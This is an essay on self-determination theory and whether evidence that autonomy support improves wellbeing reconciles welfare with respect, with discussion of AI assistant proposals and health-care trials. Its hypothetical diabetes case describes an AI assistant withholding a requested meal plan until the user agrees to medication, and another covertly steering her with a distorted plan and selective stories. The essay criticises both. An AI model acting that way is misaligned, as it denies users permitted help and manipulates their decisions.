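# Self-determination theory's evidence that supporting autonomy promotes wellbeing, and whether it reconciles welfare with respect

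## The conflict between welfare and respect, and the claim that evidence removes it

Self-determination theory is a psychological theory of motivation. Its founders, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, hold that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (closeness to others) to do well. Much of the research concerns the guidance that doctors, teachers, managers and parents give. Psychologists in this tradition compare autonomy support with controlling guidance. Autonomy support means taking the person's perspective, giving reasons, offering real options and avoiding pressure. Controlling guidance works through orders, threats, rewards, shame or guilt. The psychologists report that people who receive autonomy support are better motivated, keep to treatment longer and feel better.

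If self-determination theorists are right that supporting autonomy promotes wellbeing, their finding bears on an old problem in ethics, which is that caring about people's welfare can conflict with respecting them. A doctor who cares only about her patient's welfare may want to frighten him into quitting smoking, even though respecting him may mean letting him continue. But if frightening people works badly and makes them miserable, then concern for his welfare also gives her a reason not to do it. John Stuart Mill hoped for a similar reconciliation in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that people gain more by leaving one another free than by managing one another's happiness.

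The adviser who cares only about welfare used to be a philosopher's thought experiment, but some recent proposals for AI assistants come close to describing one. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode of their assistants that they train and evaluate for users' long-term wellbeing instead of for approval of the next reply. They compare this mode to a mentor or therapist who will tell people things they do not want to hear. Laukkonen and colleagues, in *Positive Alignment* (2026), ask when such a system might resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of that user's longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes that assistants owe users a fiduciary's duty to serve their best interests, considers the worry that an assistant asked for tips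 on the best vape would refuse because vaping is unhealthy.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in which Anthropic sets out how its AI assistant should behave, asks the assistant to care about users' "deep interests" and also to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. The conflict between welfare and respect arises here as the question of whether one assistant can always do both.

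### Welfare, wellbeing, respect and paternalism

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Wellbeing is the narrower set of things the studies measure, mainly reported mood, vitality, life satisfaction and symptoms. The two can differ. Anderson and colleagues mention a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker who enjoys the cigarette but despises the habit. The woman's pain score or the smoker's pleasure score would be a poor guide to how well either life is going.

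Respect means treating a competent person as entitled to decide their own affairs, whatever the effect on their welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes the capacity to decide for oneself from having others honour and heed one's decisions. Respect, as used here, concerns what other people do once a person has decided.

Paternalism is interfering with or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, had mainly coercion in mind, such as laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets. Advisers rarely coerce anyone, so the wider test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suits them better. On that test, one person acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

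- the act (or omission) interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

Lying can count as interference, and so can withholding information that the person has a right to.

On a view that goes back to Immanuel Kant, deciding for a competent adult wrongs that person, even if the decision turns out well. People have the standing to run their own lives because they can reason about how to live, and someone who overrides them treats them as a means to their own good. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes a milder version, in which intervening against a competent person's will shows less respect than letting her make her own mistakes, but might still be justified.

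Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes two liberal arguments against paternalism. One is that allowing it tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The other is that it violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad. Evidence about wellbeing bears directly on the argument about harm. A more ambitious claim is that the same evidence also removes the objection based on rights.

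### Four replies to one request

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A doctor tells a woman that she has type 2 diabetes and recommends tablets. She goes home and asks an AI assistant for a week of meals that will help keep her blood sugar down, adding that she doesn't want to start medication. She is an adult, she understood what the doctor told her, and she is in no immediate danger. The assistant has good reason to expect that she would do better with the tablets.

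The assistant might try to pressure her by writing that refusing treatment is irresponsible and that her children will have to look after her when she loses a foot. It might also refuse to write the meal plan until she promises to fill the prescription.

Or the assistant might send an autonomy-supportive reply that asks what puts her off the tablets. The reply explains why the doctor recommended them and what years of high blood sugar can do to eyes, kidneys and nerves. It also says that changing diet is enough for some people but not for others. It says she could start the tablets alongside the new meals, or ask her doctor about trying the meals first and testing again in three months. The assistant writes the meal plan whichever she prefers.

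A reply that covertly steered her would be just as friendly. The assistant would write a meal plan stricter than necessary, expecting her to tire of it. It would slip in a few cheerful stories about people who felt better on tablets and leave out the people who managed without them. Two weeks later she would decide to try medication and feel that the idea was her own.

The literal reply is seven days of meals and a shopping list, with nothing about medication at all.

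Two of these assistants are plainly paternalistic on the Stanford test. The pressuring assistant puts a condition on help she asked for, and the steering assistant distorts the information she is using to decide. Both act for her good and without her consent. The autonomy-supportive assistant also raises something she did not ask about, but it takes nothing away from her. Dworkin similarly argues, about laws that compel sellers to disclose facts, that giving people information a rational person would want for a decision does not interfere with their liberty.

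The steering reply resembles a "nudge", a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open, such as putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Economists and lawyers have long defended nudges. One suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism is that a nudge limits autonomy when the person, on learning of it, would reject the influence and it would stop working. Many nudges pass this test. In one study of end-of-life care, a default option kept its effect even after people learned that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness. The diabetes assistant's trick would probably stop working once the person learned of it.

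Anderson and colleagues would call the literal reply the work of a "concierge". They complain that current assistants take this role by default, which reduces respecting autonomy to doing what one is told, though a user who wants to be left alone about her tablets may disagree.

### The convergence claim

The convergence claim is that whatever best promotes a person's welfare is also what respect for that person requires. Spelled out as an argument, it runs:

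1. Autonomy support raises wellbeing more than controlling guidance does.
2. Measured wellbeing tracks welfare.
3. Autonomy support, as psychologists study it, is what respect demands.
4. So an adviser who maximizes welfare will act respectfully.

Few people state the claim this baldly, but similar claims have been published. Neufeld's (2025) *When I say autonomy*, a short essay for medical educators, concludes that supporting patients' autonomy is both an ethical imperative and the best clinical practice. Arvanitis and Kalliris (2017), in *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship*, apply the idea to law. They argue that the real problem with paternalism is that it undermines people's authorship of their own lives and can thwart their psychological needs, whereas theorists have usually treated it as a clash between wellbeing and freedom. They want governments to settle disputes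 over values by examining how each policy affects people's psychological needs.

Premise 1 is a causal claim, so the best evidence for it comes from randomized trials and meta-analyses that pool them, while surveys are weaker evidence. Deci and Ryan (2008) report that autonomous motivation (acting because one values or enjoys the activity) is reliably associated with psychological health. This association does not by itself show that autonomous motivation improves psychological health. Their earlier review, *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy*, covers benefits for persistence, relationships and wellbeing across cultures.

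The premise also compares only two of the diabetes assistant's four replies, the supportive one and the pressuring one. If it is true, an assistant that wants the woman to flourish has a reason to prefer the supportive reply. It does not yet give the assistant a reason for or against steering her in secret or just sending the recipes. Arvanitis and Kalliris argue that manipulation damages autonomy, but they base this partly on the claim that people will experience manipulated choices as controlling, and the steering reply works because she does not notice it.

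No trial can establish premise 2, because it depends partly on what makes a life go well, which is a matter for philosophical argument. It also depends on whether the questionnaires are any good, which psychologists can test. Someone who thinks that welfare consists of health, long life and freedom from depression can treat most of the question as empirical. Someone else may think that being respected as an independent agent is itself part of a good life. In that case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism points out, whether paternalism leaves a person better off is partly a moral question. A defender of convergence might want to adopt this richer notion of welfare, but the more respect they build into the definition, the less the convergence depends on the trials. The richer notion also doesn't guarantee convergence, because an adviser who maximizes total welfare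 can give up some respect to get more of another ingredient.

To assess premise 3, we can compare what researchers measure with what respect requires. Bradshaw and Ryan, in *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, note that a few self-report items are often enough to assess autonomy, because it is so prominent in people's experience. Neufeld states that autonomy in this theory is the experience of acting willingly, not decision-making power. In one of his illustrations, a doctor presents an insulin regimen to a man newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, who quietly asks, "Do I have a choice?" The doctor replies that it may feel as though there is only one path, but that they can decide together what makes sense for his life. She draws out his fear of needles and his worries about cost, and they build a plan around his wish to walk his children to school. She is kind and skilful, but she never quite answers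 his question, because she doesn't tell him whether he may say no.

Supporting autonomy is easily confused with respecting it. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 184 data sets on health behaviour, including diabetes care, Ng and colleagues examined, among other things, whether the health care climate supported patients' autonomy. In its summary, the science news site Medical Xpress (2012) called this "respect for patients' autonomy". The two may usually go together, but a patient can find a doctor warm and supportive without ever learning how that doctor would respond to an outright refusal.

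Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion. A trial can show an average benefit without every participant benefiting, and supporting autonomy can work better than controlling guidance without working better than every alternative. Arvanitis and Kalliris themselves allow some paternalism. On their account, a mild measure can be compatible with self-authorship if it affects few options and the person endorses it or very probably would. The conclusion is also only about conduct, since an adviser could do everything that respect requires purely because it is effective.

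Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism with separate safeguards rather than relying on convergence: the user chooses the mode, sees a brief reason whenever the assistant pushes back, and can overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels may still steer people. If the convergence claim were true without exception, an assistant that maximized its user's welfare would already behave as the safeguards require, and they would matter only as protection against mistakes.

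### How to read an effect size

Evidence for premise 1 comes as effect sizes, which put results from different questionnaires on a common scale. The letter *d* stands for the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread around the average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

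If scores on a 100-point wellbeing scale have a standard deviation of 20, and patients with supportive advisers average 64 while those with controlling advisers average 60, then *d* is 4/20, or 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 supported patients would score above the other group's average, compared with 50 if there were no effect. With a *d* of 0.5, about 69 would. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these are rules of thumb, and a small gain in something important can be worth having.

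The statistic *g* is *d* with a correction, because small studies slightly overstate the difference. The correction lowers *d* by about 4 percent in a study of 20 people and by less than half a percent in a study of 200, so the two are interchangeable for most purposes.

A correlation, *r*, measures how closely two things vary together across people. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1, and 0.1 is usually called small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. If patients' ratings of how supportive their doctors are correlate at 0.3 with how well those patients feel, that share is 9 percent. We can't tell from the correlation which way the influence runs. Supportive doctors may make patients feel better, or patients who feel better may rate their doctors more generously.

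## How autonomy support is supposed to work

Self-determination theorists explain the link between supportive advice and wellbeing as a chain of causes. Patrick and Williams (2012), in *Self-determination theory*, describe how it should run in health care. For the woman with diabetes, whose doctor has recommended tablets that she doesn't want, the steps would be these:

1. The doctor talks the tablets over with her in an autonomy-supportive way.
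2. The conversation satisfies her psychological needs. She comes away feeling free to decide, able to manage her condition, and understood.
3. Her motivation changes. If she takes the tablets, she does so because she thinks they are worth taking, and not because the doctor will be cross with her.
4. She keeps taking them when nobody is checking. Her blood sugar falls. She also feels better, partly because she is healthier and partly because satisfying the needs is directly good for her.

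Pressure can also work for a while. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, accept that rewards and punishments can powerfully motivate immediate behaviour, but predict that people will not keep the behaviour up once the rewards or punishments stop. A doctor who believes this has a strong reason not to bully a patient into decades of daily tablets. He has a weaker reason when he needs her cooperation only once, say for a vaccination, because her motivation doesn't have to last.

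### What makes something a need

The need for autonomy is a need to act willingly, so people can satisfy it while relying on others. Competence is the experience of being effective. Relatedness includes caring for others as well as receiving their care.

In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, their 2000 statement of the theory, Deci and Ryan define a need as a psychological "nutriment", something people must have to grow and stay well, not just something they want. We know that plants need water because they flourish with it and wither without it, and Deci and Ryan think we can identify psychological needs in the same way. They claim that nobody develops healthily while one of the three needs is neglected, "whether or not the individuals consciously valued these needs".

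There is some evidence for that last claim. *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people in Peru, China, Belgium and the United States. People whose needs were better satisfied reported more vitality and life satisfaction, even if they said they did not want those needs satisfied. The paper describes these people as having "benefitted", but an association does not show that need satisfaction caused the difference.

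Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, list nine criteria that a proposed new need would have to meet. Self-esteem fails, for example, because it depends mostly on the three existing needs. Another criterion is that frustrating the need must do harm, and they distinguish frustration from mere lack. An employee who doesn't feel especially close to his colleagues lacks some relatedness, but if he feels they are shutting him out, the need is frustrated and he is worse off.

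Deci and Ryan also point out that hungry people look harder for food, whereas people who go without autonomy often adapt and stop looking for it. So on their view, if the woman says she would rather the doctor just told her what to do, that doesn't show she would be better off that way. A doctor who kept offering her choices for this reason would be acting on his own judgement of what is good for her.

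### Five kinds of motivation

Deci and Ryan arrange motivation on a continuum by how much people experience it as their own. The table lists the kinds of motivation from least to most autonomous.

| Kind of motivation | What moves the person | A reason for taking the tablets |
|---|---|---|
| External | Rewards or punishments from others | "My husband shouts at me if I skip them." |
| Introjected | Guilt, shame or pride | "I'd be ashamed to let my doctor down." |
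| Identified | The value of the result | "I want to protect my eyesight." |
| Integrated | The fit with one's other values and goals | "Staying well goes with everything else I want from life." |
| Intrinsic | Interest or enjoyment | "I like seeing what they do to my readings." |

External and introjected motivation count as controlled, while identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation count as autonomous. The intrinsic reason is a little strained, since hardly anyone takes tablets for enjoyment. Patrick and Williams accept that many health behaviours are likely to be extrinsic, meaning that people do them for some further result. The doctor can realistically hope for identified or integrated motivation. A person can also have more than one kind of motivation at once. Patrick and Williams give the example of a health researcher who exercises because he values his health and because he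 would feel guilty about not doing what he prescribes to others.

Internalization is the process of adopting someone else's goal or rule as one's own. Deci and Ryan regard it as a natural tendency that other people can help or hinder. Liking her doctor and understanding what to do may be enough for the woman to take the tablets out of guilt, but to make the goal fully her own, she also needs freedom to think it over and adapt it. Internalization means accepting the doctor's goal, so if she thinks it over and says no, she has not internalized it, though she may have acted autonomously.

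An adviser who looks only at effort may not be able to tell whether someone is acting willingly or out of guilt. Deci and Ryan describe a 1989 study of schoolchildren in which both introjected and identified reasons for doing schoolwork were associated with children saying they tried hard and parents saying their children were motivated. But children with more introjected reasons were more anxious and coped worse with failure, while those with more identified reasons enjoyed school more and coped better.

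### What a supportive adviser does

Most of the techniques below come from Patrick and Williams's list for clinicians, with the diabetes case filled in:

- **Giving a rationale:** the doctor explains how lower blood sugar protects her eyes and kidneys.
- **Acknowledging feelings:** before recommending anything, he asks what she thinks of taking a tablet every day, and he accepts her reluctance as reasonable.
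- **Offering choice:** he sets out several treatments that work and takes up ideas of her own.
- **Exploring values:** he asks what she wants to be well for, and how treatment would help or get in the way.
- **Avoiding controlling language:** he says "you could" where another doctor might say "you must", and he doesn't shame her.

In *Brick by Brick*, their history of the theory, Ryan and Deci cite evidence that tone of voice alone can convey control. They also report a 1994 laboratory experiment in which giving a rationale, acknowledging feelings and emphasising choice each led people to do more of a dull task in their free time.

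A doctor who supports autonomy still recommends things and gives a rationale, and Patrick and Williams want the options he offers to have evidence behind them. This differs from permissiveness, which here means letting people do as they like and leaving them to it. A permissive doctor wouldn't need a rationale, because he wouldn't recommend anything. The AI assistant was permissive when it sent the woman seven days of meals without mentioning medication.

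Structure means clear expectations and practical help in meeting them, and it mainly serves the need for competence. Patrick and Williams recommend accurate feedback, help with obstacles and a plan that suits the patient's level of skill. When a smoker relapses after two weeks, they suggest that the clinician discuss what the smoker achieved in that time and what she learned about her triggers. A doctor can provide plenty of structure in a controlling way ("One at eight every morning, and report to me on Friday"), or offer a free choice with no structure, which may leave the patient unsure what to do.

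### How researchers measure each step

Researchers usually measure autonomy support by giving patients the Health Care Climate Questionnaire. *Health-Care, Self-Determination Theory Questionnaire Packet* (Williams, Ryan and Deci, 2022) includes a six-item version, in which patients rate from 1 to 7 how far their practitioners "provided me with choices and options" and "understand how I see things". For smokers, the item on choice adds "including not quitting", so it covers refusal. Another item concerns the practitioner's confidence in the patient's ability to change, which is closer to support for competence. Researchers therefore can't tell from patients' average scores which kind of support helped.

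Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues describe a scale that measures the needs themselves, in which people rate 24 statements. "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" measures satisfied autonomy, and "I feel pressured to do too many things" measures frustrated autonomy.

Motivation has its own scale, the *Treatment Self-Regulation Questionnaire (TSRQ)* (2022). In the diabetes version, patients rate 19 reasons for looking after themselves, from other people being "mad at me" to finding it "exciting" to keep their glucose in a healthy range. Researchers average the autonomous reasons and the controlled reasons separately, and sometimes subtract one average from the other:

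$$\text{relative autonomy} = \text{average autonomous score} - \text{average controlled score}$$

A patient who averages 6 on the autonomous reasons and 4 on the controlled ones gets a relative autonomy score of 2. A patient who averages 3 and 1 gets the same score, though she has much less motivation of either kind.

Some of the scoring is debatable. "I just do it because my doctor said to" counts as controlled, but a patient might say this because she has good reason to trust her doctor and is happy to leave the details to him. The theory allows for willing reliance on an expert, but this item can't distinguish it from submission. The items also don't always separate guilt from genuine endorsement. In an earlier version for people entering alcohol treatment, some under court order, the guilt items grouped with the personally valued reasons. The scale's developers think the external pressure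 was so coercive that guilt seemed internal by comparison.

Wellbeing measures are mostly self-reports too, of things like vitality, life satisfaction and depressive symptoms. If the same patient fills in all these questionnaires, a good mood may raise all her scores. Behaviour and health are easier to check independently, through attendance records, body weight or blood tests. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which diabetic patients who found their clinic more supportive felt more competent, which in turn predicted better blood sugar control. Of these measures, only blood sugar came from a laboratory. Ryan and colleagues defend self-reports as a way to study a person's own perspective, and point to experiments and brain studies that supplement them.

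### From puzzles to needs

The theory began with an experiment on rewards. In 1971 Deci brought college students in for three sessions on separate days and let them choose between solving interesting puzzles and reading magazines. He paid some of them for the puzzles they solved, but only in the second session. In the third, the students he had paid spent less time on the puzzles than the others did.

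Later experiments found that threats, surveillance and deadlines also reduced people's interest in an activity, while choice and acknowledgement of their feelings increased it. The result about rewards was controversial. In 1996 two behaviourists, Eisenberger and Cameron, argued from a meta-analysis that the effect was largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan answered in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 studies, in which tangible rewards undermined interest when people received them for doing the activity. Ryan and Deci add that rewards reduce interest when people experience them as controlling, but can increase it when people take them as a sign that they have done well.

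Because these experiments used activities people already enjoyed, they don't show how anyone comes to take tablets willingly. Deci and Ryan took up that question in the 1980s in their work on internalization. Supportive conditions seemed to help with internalization too, and to be associated with greater wellbeing. By 2000 they were attributing all these findings to the same three needs, and wrote that they could not make sense of the results without those needs.

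### The satisfaction of being useful

The economist Sugden (2024) objects in *Self-realisation and Usefulness* that the theory is still too close to those puzzles. Deci and Ryan treat intrinsic motivation as the model of self-determined activity, so Sugden concludes that their ideal of human life is play. He has a stake in the dispute, since other economists, for example in *Taking psychology seriously*, have used the theory against his proposal for judging economies by the opportunities they give people.

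Sugden washes the dishes with his wife every evening and finds it mildly pleasant. He wouldn't do it if the dishes were already clean, so on Deci and Ryan's definition his motivation is extrinsic. But he feels no pressure, and he isn't making himself do something he would rather avoid. He also describes a colleague who notices him struggling with new software and sets it up for him. Sugden thinks that in both cases people take on the purpose of the activity, which is to be useful, and he calls this "purpose-conditional motivation". He finds the three needs credible and says that washing up satisfies all of them. But he rejects how the theory classifies motives, and he calls the idea that people have an innate desire to unify all their purposes into a single self implausible, "not to say narcissistic".

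A defender can reply that extrinsic motivation may still be autonomous. The colleague accepts the value of getting the software to work, which is all that identified motivation requires. Sugden answers a similar reply by saying that helping "is not about him", but a person can value a result without thinking about himself. The theory's supporters have also studied the satisfaction of doing good. Vansteenkiste and colleagues discuss research in which feeling that one has a positive impact on others contributed to wellbeing beyond the effect of satisfying the three needs. It did not qualify as a fourth need, because feeling that one has a negative impact did not predict ill-being once the researchers controlled for frustration of the other three. They suggest that it may be the "giving" side of relatedness.

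I think these replies deal with most of the objection to the theory, but they do less for its questionnaires.

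## What trials in health care found

The theory predicts that a supportive doctor will make patients healthier and happier. Researchers can test this by comparing people who are given a supportive programme with people who aren't. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 such studies, with 30,088 participants. In 58 of them, researchers assigned participants to groups at random. The other 15 were quasi-experiments, in which researchers formed the groups in some other way, such as by comparing patients at two clinics. Deci and Ryan co-wrote the review.

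Most of the programmes encouraged exercise, and fewer dealt with diet or smoking. Many trained someone the participants already knew, such as a doctor, a fitness instructor or a spouse. The average programme lasted a little over four months. The participants were 35 on average, and most studies aimed to prevent disease, so patients like the woman with diabetes make up a small part of this evidence.

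### The average effects

A positive *g* in this table means people in the programme did better than the comparison group. The 95 percent interval is the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the result isn't statistically significant.

| Outcome | When measured | Studies | *g* | 95% interval | *g* without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health behaviour | End of programme | 49 | 0.45 | 0.33 to 0.57 | 0.40 |
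| Health behaviour | Follow-up | 28 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Psychological health | End of programme | 22 | 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.45 | no outliers |
| Psychological health | Follow-up | 10 | 0.14 | −0.09 to 0.36 | no outliers |
| Physical health | End of programme | 16 | 0.04 | −0.15 to 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Physical health | Follow-up | 14 | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.53 | 0.25 |

To put the 0.29 for psychological health in plainer terms, imagine picking one person at random from the programme and one from the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the person from the programme is doing better is

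$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a *g* of 0.29 this comes to 0.58, so the treated person does better in about 58 of every 100 such pairs. With no effect it would be 50. For health behaviour at the end of the programme it is about 62.

The convergence claim depends most on psychological health, which here includes depression and quality of life. The benefit was clear when the programmes ended, but at follow-up it was half the size and no longer statistically significant. The follow-up estimate comes from only ten studies, and its confidence interval extends up to 0.36, so a lasting benefit may have gone undetected.

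The results for physical health depend on which studies are included, so they can't support much of a conclusion. With all the studies included, the interventions had no significant benefit when they ended and a small one at follow-up. Ntoumanis and colleagues consider the later benefit important because the body takes time to respond to better habits. But when they dropped one outlying study at each point, the benefit at the end became significant and the one at follow-up was no longer significant.

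Some of the averages may also be too high. Only 26 percent of the studies kept participants from knowing which group they were in, and only 11 percent kept this from the people collecting the data. Someone who has spent four months with a kind and attentive counsellor may be inclined to report feeling better. Good trials also hide the next assignment from whoever is enrolling participants, so that nobody can steer promising people into the programme. Studies that did this properly found smaller gains in psychological health.

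Small studies reported larger effects on behaviour and psychological health than big ones did. This pattern appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, though it can also appear when small studies are less careful.

Quasi-experiments found larger effects on behaviour than randomized trials did. Another meta-analysis, restricted to 65 randomized tests, put the average effect on health behaviour at *d* = 0.23. After correction for signs of publication bias, the estimate was still above zero but could be as low as 0.15. If one person who received the intervention and one who didn't were picked at random, the first would have the healthier behaviour about 56 times in 100 at the original estimate and 54 at the lowest corrected one. An effect of this size might still be worth having if a doctor can produce it just by talking to patients differently.

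The programmes also differed in how well they worked. Ntoumanis and colleagues estimate that 73 percent of the variation in psychological results at the end of the programmes reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. If we treat the studies as roughly equal in size, their figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3 around the average of 0.29. On that rough estimate, nearly one programme in five either doesn't improve people's psychological health or makes it worse.

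### Counselling for smokers

*Testing a self-determination theory intervention for motivating tobacco cessation* (Williams, McGregor and colleagues, 2006) reports one of the best-known trials in this tradition, which randomly assigned 1,006 adult smokers to intensive treatment or community care. The participants were relatively poor and had little education. The researchers recruited them for a study of smokers' health and did not require them to want to quit. People in the intensive group had counselling sessions over six months, in which practitioners discussed their health with them in a way meant to support their autonomy and competence.

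The treated smokers felt more supported, reported more autonomous motivation and felt more able to quit, and more of them did quit. In a second paper on the trial, *A self‐determination multiple risk intervention trial to improve smokers' health*, Williams, McGregor and colleagues (2006) found that 6.2 percent of the treated group stayed off tobacco for twelve months, compared with 2.4 percent of the community-care group. Practitioners would have to treat 26 smokers for one more to stop for a year. Treated participants' LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, also fell further, by 8.9 milligrams per decilitre compared with 4.1. The share of their calories that came from fat changed no more than the other group's.

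An extra year without tobacco for one smoker in 26 is a worthwhile result, especially among people who hadn't all set out to quit. The cause is harder to identify, because the treated smokers had more contact with practitioners than the others did and used more medication to help them quit. A defender of the theory can say that autonomy support should work this way, since people who really want to stop will use the help available. But regular contact and easier access to medication might have produced some of the benefit even if the practitioners had been controlling.

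Williams and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which feeling supported led to more autonomous motivation and a stronger sense of competence, both of which led to quitting. They concluded that the trial supported a causal role for autonomy support. Smokers were randomly assigned to the treatment, so the treatment as a whole very probably caused the difference in quitting. But how supported the treated smokers felt was not randomized, so that part of the model has the same difficulties establishing causation as any survey.

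### Training for physiotherapists

A trial in Dublin came closer to isolating the effect of how practitioners talk. Lonsdale, Hall and colleagues (2012) set out the plan in *Communication style and exercise compliance in physiotherapy (CONNECT)*, before the results were in. Physiotherapists at six of the twelve clinics, chosen at random, would have eight hours of training in autonomy-supportive communication. All the physiotherapists would attend a one-hour refresher on treating chronic low back pain.

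The training had five stages, called ask, advise, agree, assist and arrange. A trained physiotherapist began with open questions, explained what was known about back pain and which treatments were likely to help, and set goals jointly with the patient. The physiotherapist then discussed what might get in the way of the exercises and gave the patient a diary to keep at home. Patients were not told whether their physiotherapist had taken the course, so their ratings could not simply reflect knowing which group they were in.

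*Communication Skills Training for Practitioners to Increase Patient Adherence to Home-based Rehabilitation* (Lonsdale, Hall and colleagues, 2017) reported results for 255 patients. Patients in both groups attended about three sessions, so extra appointments don't explain the trained physiotherapists' results. Physiotherapists in both groups gave mostly similar advice, although the trained group gave more on specific back exercises and overcoming fear of movement.

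The results for adherence were mixed. Patients of trained physiotherapists rated themselves 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale for following the advice they got (*d* = 0.28). The difference was significant at weeks 1, 4 and 12, but not at week 24, which the researchers had chosen beforehand as the main point of comparison. The effect may not have faded by then, since the estimate was still 0.25 and the trial was only big enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 reliably. More worryingly, the patients didn't do a larger share of their prescribed back exercises and weren't more physically active, and the physiotherapists didn't find them more cooperative in the clinic. Lonsdale and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which parts of the advice the patients were following.

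Even if the patients did follow more of the advice, the training had no significant overall effect on their pain, everyday function or quality of life. When the researchers looked at men and women separately, men improved in function whichever group they were in, while women improved only if their physiotherapist had been on the course. By week 24, women in the trained group scored 4.94 points better on a disability questionnaire on which 3.5 points is enough to matter to patients. But the researchers had not predicted this benefit, and nothing they measured explained it, so another trial would need to find the same thing before anyone relied on it.

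Independent experts also listened to recordings of 24 of the physiotherapists and rated how supportive they were. The trained ones scored much higher (*d* = 2.27), though their average was still only 4.57 out of 7. Patients rated the two groups almost equally after the first session, giving trained physiotherapists an average of 6.70 out of 7 for support and untrained ones 6.55. Patients may have been polite, or perhaps ordinary Dublin physiotherapists already feel supportive enough. Either way, the untrained group's score was so close to the maximum that the questionnaire left almost no room for improvement.

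Patients whose physiotherapists had received the training felt more able to do what they had been asked to do (*d* = 0.66), and fewer felt they had no reason to do it. Their autonomous motivation did not rise, but it had started at about 6.6 out of 7.

### Whether the benefit comes from autonomy

The physiotherapy patients gained mainly in competence. If this is typical, it matters for the convergence claim, because a doctor can make a patient feel capable without leaving any decisions to her. He can teach her to test her blood sugar and take her tablets on time, and praise her when she does, without ever asking whether she wants the tablets.

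In their 2012 meta-analysis, *Self-Determination Theory Applied to Health Contexts*, Ng and colleagues also used their pooled correlations to build a path model, which estimates how strongly each variable predicts the next when the others stay the same. Patients who rated their practitioners as more supportive also reported more satisfaction of all three needs. Of these needs, competence was the main predictor of psychological health, with a direct coefficient of 0.39. Autonomy predicted autonomous motivation only weakly (0.13), and autonomous motivation hardly predicted psychological health at all (0.06).

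Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives the strength of the whole route:

$$\text{support} \to \text{competence} \to \text{psychological health}: \quad 0.33 \times 0.39 \approx 0.13$$

$$\text{support} \to \text{autonomy} \to \text{autonomous motivation} \to \text{psychological health}: \quad 0.41 \times 0.13 \times 0.06 \approx 0.003$$

If one patient rates her practitioner's support one standard deviation higher than another does, the model predicts that she will be 0.13 standard deviations better off through competence, and only 0.003 better off through autonomy and autonomous motivation. An adviser who cared only about wellbeing and trusted this model would put most of his effort into building people's confidence.

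The model's estimates of the separate effects of autonomy and competence call for caution. Most of the data came from surveys, where a good mood can inflate every score. Autonomy and competence also tend to go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ntoumanis and colleagues found that the programmes that increased competence more also increased autonomy more.

Programmes can at least change people's motivation and how well their needs are met. Ntoumanis and colleagues describe a 2019 meta-analysis in which Gillison and colleagues pooled 74 studies of attempts to improve both. Gillison and colleagues found larger effects than Ntoumanis and colleagues did, perhaps because the two reviews used different criteria for including studies.

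| What the programmes changed | *g* in Ntoumanis and colleagues | *g* in Gillison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived support | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Autonomy | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Competence | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Relatedness | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.28 |
| Autonomous motivation | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Controlled motivation | 0.07 (not significant) | not calculated |

On average, the programmes gave people better reasons for exercising or quitting, but did not reduce their guilt or their sense that others were pushing them (last row). This is surprising because self-determination theory puts so much weight on avoiding pressure.

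Ntoumanis and colleagues also tested whether programmes that changed motivation more had larger benefits. Programmes that raised autonomy more did have larger psychological benefits, and this association was, if anything, stronger than the one for competence, which is the opposite of what Ng's model would suggest. For health behaviour, they found no association until they removed one unusual study. Autonomous motivation and perceived support were then associated with changes in behaviour, but satisfaction of the three needs still wasn't. They point out that few studies had measured both needs and behaviour, so they could have missed an association.

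In the review, programmes had a larger effect on behaviour (0.45) than on autonomous motivation (0.30). If they changed behaviour only by making people more autonomously motivated, the effect on behaviour should be no larger than the effect on motivation, because not all of a change in motivation carries over into behaviour. The gap could arise because the figures come from different sets of studies, and because motivation questionnaires are imprecise, which makes effects on motivation look smaller than they are. But it would also appear if the programmes helped in other ways, such as by setting goals or making plans.

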